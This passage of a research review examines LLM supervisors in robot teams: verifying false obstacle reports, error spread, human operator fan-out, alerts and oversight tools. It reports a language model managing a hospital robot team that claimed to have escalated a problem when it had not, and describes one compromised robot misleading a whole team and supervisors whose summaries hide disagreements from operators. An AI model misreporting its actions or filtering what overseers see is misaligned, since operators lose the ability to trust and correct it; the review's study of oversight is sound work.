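| A mixture, some of it off every route | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A score of 1.00 means that almost no robot travelled extra distance, so the inspectors must have checked the obstacles during their normal journeys. The one failure occurred with three robots and a barrier on every route. The fleet had no spare robot, and the inspection trip added more travel than the detours would have.

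The three other verification methods scored below zero in every condition, from −0.05 to −22.10. The first sent just enough robots to see every claimed cell while the rest stood still, the second sent the whole fleet, and the third let robots work during the inspection but fixed their roles at the start. Checking a claim was therefore worse than believing it unless the team limited which robots checked and when.

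In a fourth kind of test, the false obstacles sealed off some delivery points. A team that believed the false report could not finish, so these runs have no containment score. Bin Khalid and Min's method was the fastest with three and 12 robots, but stopping to inspect immediately was faster with six and nine. Their method waits to inspect a sealed delivery point until the remaining jobs depend on the inspection, which wastes time if few robots are free by then.

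The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit for two reasons. First, a team that accepts the false claim keeps treating the claimed obstacles as walls even after its robots see empty floor there. With 12 robots, such teams happened to observe between 62% and 87% of the claimed cells. The experiments didn't test a simple rule that removes an obstacle once a robot sees empty floor in its place, which might have prevented some of the extra travel. Second, the containment score leaves out any inspection trips made after the last delivery.

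Every claim in the experiments was false, which makes checking look more worthwhile than it would be in a normal warehouse. If accepting a false claim wastes 20 cells of travel and checking any claim takes four, checking saves travel on average only when more than one claim in five is false. All the robots were simulated and had perfect sensors.

These results measure distance and delay, so a team that scores 1.00 hasn't necessarily avoided any harm. As its one precaution, the design requires a robot to go around the obstacle if it is due to get there before the inspector. A test with some real obstacles could show whether this prevents collisions.

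### Does a supervisor stop errors or spread them?

A supervisor can notice contradictions by comparing reports from the whole team, but its own mistakes can reach every robot through the instructions it sends. The best measurements of both effects come from studies of software agents.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one worker in each team produce errors. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in teams that passed work along a line. They tested only two systems of each type, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

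Huang and colleagues argue that hierarchy has an advantage because a higher-level agent sees several answers to the same question. A robot supervisor often sees only one. If only one robot has been near aisle 4, the supervisor can't compare that robot's report with another, and hierarchy alone won't expose the mistake.

Adding checks to teams of software agents can work very well. In one coding team, a faulty agent reduced the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%. Huang and colleagues raised it to 75.0% by telling the agents to challenge one another's work and adding an inspector that corrected their messages. But an inspector can find a bug by reading the code, while to check a report that an aisle is blocked, a robot has to go and look or the supervisor needs another source of information.

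In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared team structures on six sets of software tasks, including web research and programming. They estimated how much more computation teams used than a single agent because of coordination failures.

| Structure | Error amplification (extra work) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Workers under an orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
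| Orchestrator, with some contact between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Peers that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Agents that never communicate | 17.2 | 37.0% |

Kim and colleagues report that the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent, so the factor of 17.2 in the second column does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The debating peers even completed slightly more tasks than the workers under an orchestrator. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, the amplification factor on its own had no statistically significant effect on performance.

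Kim and colleagues' counts of different error types better support the idea that an orchestrator filters out errors. Agents left out information they had already established in 8.3% of cases under an orchestrator, 11.2% in peer debate and 24.1% when they never communicated. Contradictions followed the same order, at 9.1%, 11.5% and 16.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from agents communicating at all, with a smaller additional benefit from an orchestrator.

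Xie and colleagues measured the opposite effect by starting the same error with either the supervisor or a worker. In two software frameworks with a central supervisor, an error that began with the supervisor reached 100% of the team. An error that began with a worker had an infection rate of 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it could spread only if the supervisor adopted it. If errors started equally often with each member of a team of one supervisor and four workers, the supervisor would account for 61% to 72% of the spread.

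A supervisor can therefore be good at filtering out its workers' mistakes but poor at filtering out its own. Adding a reviewer doesn't reliably solve this. Xie and colleagues also introduced an error through the first agent in each of six frameworks. The error reached every agent in five of them, including some with a reviewer or quality-assurance agent.

Other evidence on how much the supervisor matters is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that errors by an agent that assigns work did more damage than errors by the agent that carries it out. But the difference was about seven or eight problems out of 164 in each of two systems, which could be chance. Neither system was one of their hierarchical teams. On a web research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one.

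Xie and colleagues' remedy is software that divides a message into individual claims and compares each one with a record of confirmed facts. It blocks claims that contradict the record and labels unconfirmed ones as uncertain, so that agents don't treat them as facts just because they are repeated. One setting saves money by fully checking only uncertain claims from influential agents, such as the one that combines everyone's results. Across its settings, the software kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

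A robot team could keep a similar record of which robot saw the blockage, when, and with which sensor. The supervisor could then tell that a dozen detours all relied on data from one camera. The supervisor would need to label its own conclusions in the same way, or the robots would treat its guess about aisle 4 as a fact.

### When the false information is deliberate

*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) concludes that one compromised robot can mislead a whole team, and that this is hard to detect from any single robot's behaviour. In an extended version of that paper, *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that unsafe claims led to unsafe actions in all three team structures they tested. They also found that checking claims before reuse cut the violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%.

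Deliberate falsehoods also make it less useful to send a robot to check a report, because the inspector may be unreliable. Bin Khalid and Min's system accepts a single robot's scan as proof, which is reasonable in a simulation where every scan is correct. A real team would at least need to send a different robot from the one that made the report. For a claim that could put someone in danger, the team might need two inspectors with different kinds of sensor.

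## Do these roles help people oversee a robot team?

A person can also check a doubtful report. If the supervisor passed on the claim that aisle 4 is blocked, someone could open a camera feed and see within seconds that the reported pallet was a shadow. But that person may be responsible for a dozen robots, any of which can get stuck, run low on battery or send a message. LLM agents in a team also send messages to each other, and these can serve as a check only if someone reads them.

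### How many robots can one person handle?

Researchers call the number of robots that one operator can keep working the fan-out. The usual formula comes from work by Olsen, Goodrich and Wood in the early 2000s:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work before it needs attention. IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator then spends on it. If a delivery robot works alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5. The operator can help each of the five robots in turn while the other four work.

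The formula assumes that robots never need help at the same moment and that the operator can switch between them instantly. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that adds the time a robot waits while the operator finishes with another one, works out what is happening and acts. Counting these delays cut the number of vehicles one person could manage by 36% to 67%. The same cut would reduce the fan-out in the delivery example from 5 to between 1.7 and 3.2.

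A supervisor that resolved half of the robots' problems itself would raise the fan-out to 9, because each robot would need the operator about every 240 seconds instead of every 120. If its summaries also halved the time the operator spent on each problem, to 15 seconds, the fan-out would rise to 17 (240/15 + 1).

However, fan-out, the number of robots a person can keep working, doesn't measure how well the person oversees them. If a supervisor never escalated anything, fan-out would be infinite and the operator would have no oversight. In the hospital study, GPT-4o's manager would score better on fan-out than o3's because it escalated less than half as often, even though only a person could have solved the problem.

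### What a supervisor could add, and what it could hide

A supervisor lets the operator give one instruction instead of one per robot. It can also condense a dozen status messages into a few lines and pass on only the problems that need a person. The agents write to each other in ordinary language, so people can read the record afterwards. In SRI's *Robot teams that talk to humans*, researcher Han-Pang Chiu says language models let robots describe what they see, what they are doing and why.

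That claim comes from a developer, and a readable explanation can still be false. One language model managing a hospital robot team reported that it had escalated the problem when it hadn't.

The main argument against a supervisor is that the operator may see only what the supervisor passes on. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) discusses this risk for nuclear power plants, where LLM agents might advise the operators without controlling the plant. The paper is a design argument and reports no experiment. In one of its examples, some agents are discussing a procedure assuming that a pump is available, while others have established that it isn't. If a coordinating agent merges the two discussions into one smooth summary, the operator may never learn about the disagreement.

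Silence can also mislead, because an agent that has crashed looks the same in a chat as one with nothing to add, and the other agents may treat both as agreeing. Hildebrandt suggests that agents send a "pass" message when they have nothing to contribute. In a robot team, this would help the operator tell a robot with no problems from one that has lost its connection.

Even with access to the full conversation, an operator who joins late has to reconstruct events from a long transcript under time pressure. Hildebrandt therefore argues that adding a person to the agents' chat doesn't give that person control.

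A good supervisor can also make the operator less watchful. Suppose an operator who watches the robots directly misses 15% of problems, and a supervisor misses 10%. If the operator keeps watching just as carefully and the two make independent mistakes, only 1.5% of problems get past both. If the operator stops watching and relies on the supervisor, 10% go unnoticed. That is still better than the operator alone, but relying on a supervisor that misses 20% would be worse.

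### What alerts do to an operator's attention

Bahodi and colleagues tested a simple form of this help on 21 people, most of them students. Participants supervised three or six simulated robots that followed set routes on a map, with or without a warning icon in a list beside the map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its route. Unless the participant steered it back first, it either corrected itself or stopped six seconds later.

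The team produced the same number of problems whether it had three robots or six, so people overseeing the larger team mainly had more places to look. Without warnings, participants took about 1.2 seconds longer to correct a drifting robot in the larger team. With warnings, the difference was only 0.2 seconds, which could easily be due to chance.

Warnings made the most difference with six robots. Participants reacted about 2.1 seconds faster, and the median number of complete stops fell from two to zero. With three robots, they reacted about one second faster, but the number of stops did not change significantly.

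More than half of the participants also said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back rather than to monitor them. Bahodi and colleagues conclude that people reacted to individual events and lost their overview of the team.

This did little harm in the experiment because the icon appeared whenever a robot drifted. A language model that decides what to escalate will miss some problems, and an operator who has stopped looking at the map is unlikely to notice them. The experiment didn't include missed warnings, so it didn't measure the harm they would do.

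The study does show that operators' impressions can be misleading. Two-thirds of the participants said that none of the conditions was unmanageable, although they performed clearly worse with six robots and no warnings. Participants also rated the robots as more capable when there were six of them. All the robots followed the same program, but the same number of problems was spread across more robots, so each one failed half as often. An operator might therefore trust a large team more even if the team as a whole caused just as much trouble.

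Too many failures can instead make people less willing to help a robot. In an experiment that Bahodi and colleagues cite, 81.3% of people who had not seen the robot fail were willing to help it, compared with 59.4% of those who had watched it make two major errors. A supervisor that keeps escalating minor problems might similarly lose the operator's attention.

The study supports clear alerts for operators of larger teams, but its warnings came from fixed code, so it doesn't test a supervisor that writes summaries. Each condition also lasted only two and a half minutes. The study counted stopped robots, which is closer to a safety measure than task success is, but nobody could get hurt in the simulation.

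### Asking a person when the agents disagree

*HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines a supervisor, checks by each robot's own agent and a human operator. All the agents run on GPT-4o. In one test on real robots, the operator asked a team to find all the apples in a laboratory. A command like this passes through the system in four steps.

1. The supervisor, called the assistant, reads the request and a profile of each robot, including its type, its battery level and whether it can climb stairs.
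2. It gives each robot a subtask. The robot's own agent checks whether the robot can do it and, if not, asks for a different allocation.
3. The robots start work. If one gets stuck, it alerts the assistant, which asks every robot for its location, battery level and progress.
4. The assistant reallocates the work, and the robots' agents check their new subtasks.

The operator can follow all this in a group chat and step in by addressing the whole team or one robot. The operator can also message each robot in a private chat that the other agents can't see. This bypasses the supervisor, whose plans then don't account for the private command. If the operator privately sent a robot into the lift from the earlier example, the assistant might send another one in after it.

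When the assistant reallocates work, it uses its own summary of earlier allocations instead of the full chat. This keeps the prompt short, which Li and colleagues say reduces errors. But if the assistant leaves a correction out of the summary, the next plan may also omit it, which is the risk Hildebrandt describes.

The main experiment used 50 simulated tasks in five settings, including a house, a shop and an office. Each task needed at least three robots of different kinds, and the researchers ran it ten times. They limited the person's role to keep the comparison with fully automatic systems fair. If a robot's agent and the assistant disagreed during a reallocation, they could ask the person, who answered yes or no once. The person was a robotics expert who knew the benchmark and answered correctly every time.

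| Version | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.4% | 15.0 |
| Without the person | 88.2% | 17.0 |
| Without the person or the robots' checks | 76.6% | 24.2 |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the person's contribution, 4.2 percentage points. If all 500 runs per version were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.5 to 7.9 points. Ten attempts at the same task probably aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The robots' own checks added 11.6 points, nearly three times as much as the person did.

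The paper's abstract reports a 4.76% improvement over the best existing methods, but this figure matches the relative gain from adding the person, which raised HMCF's success rate from 88.2% to 92.4% (92.4/88.2 = 1.0476). The best existing method, the hybrid with local checks from Chen and colleagues, succeeded 88.0% of the time, only 0.2 points less than HMCF without the person.

The experiment shows that a correct answer from a person is useful when two agents disagree, but it didn't measure how often a busy operator would give one. The person had no other work to do and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, understood the simple tasks correctly. The system also consulted the person only after a disagreement. If a robot's agent and the assistant both accepted an impossible subtask, neither would ask for help, and two agents that run on the same model are likely to share some mistakes.

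The apple search used two wheeled rovers and a robot dog. When an obstacle stopped the smaller rover, the assistant gave its task to the larger one. The dog stood up and jumped to look for apples on the table and chairs. None of the robots could reach the apples, so the system asked the operator for help. Li and colleagues describe the search as a success but give no success rate for the real robots. Because the request was for physical help, it gives little evidence of whether the operator could have caught a bad decision.

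### When the person can see the table

RoCo's test with a human partner had no supervisor between the person and the robot. The person moved blocks from cups to the table, and a single robot arm then put them in a bin. The arm's GPT-4 agent discussed each step with the person in writing and relied on descriptions from a vision model connected to an overhead camera. Because the test used only one arm, it provides evidence about human correction but not about robot teams.

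Mandi and colleagues compared two kinds of partner, one that corrected mistakes in the scene descriptions and the agent's replies, and one that did not.

| Task | Person corrects mistakes | Person gives no corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks start in random positions | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Blocks must move in a fixed order | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Runs with corrections had two more successes in each row, but ten runs per setting are too few to measure the benefit. For the first row, the 95% interval for the difference is about −14 to 54 percentage points. Across both rows, 17 of 20 runs succeeded with corrections and 13 of 20 without, with an interval of −6 to 46 points. If the true rates were 85% and 65%, researchers would need about 70 runs with each kind of partner to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

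A benefit is plausible, because the vision model caused most of the problems. When it misidentified a block, the arm sometimes picked up the wrong one and failed the task. The partner could look at the table and correct the model's description.

An operator who sees only the supervisor's summary can't check whether the vision model is right. If the vision model reports a red block as green, the summary will probably contain the same error, and nothing in the text will look wrong. To catch this kind of mistake, the operator needs a camera view or another source that doesn't pass through the supervisor.

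### Taking over a team that is already at work

Developers are now demonstrating language-model agents that direct several kinds of physical robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Agentic AI for Robot Teams* (2026) describes a presentation on this work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in the United States, including hardware demonstrations and practical lessons. In September 2025, APL and Microsoft demonstrated an AI planner that coordinates a mixed team. The laboratory says the research shows how different robots could "one day" work together on complex missions. These demonstrations are evidence that the agents can direct robots, but not that a person can supervise the result.

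The second question matters most when the operator has other work. *Heads-Up, Hands-Off Medic-Robot Teaming with Foundation Models and Agentic AI* (Handelman, 2026) presents APL research, sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, on robots that work with medics. A medic treating a casualty can't watch a map or read a chat, and may look up only after the robots have changed their plan several times.

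Hildebrandt proposes tools that would let an operator ask what has changed since a given time, where the agents disagree, which claims rest on current data and what needs a human decision. Each reading would carry its source and the time it was taken. The operator could also pause the agents' discussion and inspect the evidence. Pausing the discussion may not be enough with robots, because a drone keeps flying and an arm may finish its last movement.

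Hildebrandt also suggests testing whether a trained operator who returns to the system after an absence can identify its current state, the unresolved problems and the decisions that need a person. Researchers could run this test on a robot team with and without a supervisor, and make some of the supervisor's reports false. They could then measure how long operators take to catch up and how many false reports they believe. Neither HMCF's experiment nor Bahodi and colleagues' could measure misplaced trust, because the person in the first was always right and the warnings in the second never missed a drifting robot.

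### When does a supervisor count as safety equipment?

Under the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), software can be a safety component if it has a safety function, is sold separately, and would endanger people if it failed. The machine must also be able to work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place. A safety function serves to remove or reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk.

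A supervisor that only routes messages or delegates work probably wouldn't meet this definition, even if operators relied on it to warn them of danger. An authoriser sold as a separate product to block unsafe actions might meet it. The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, and this exemption probably covers many of the prototypes researchers have tested so far.
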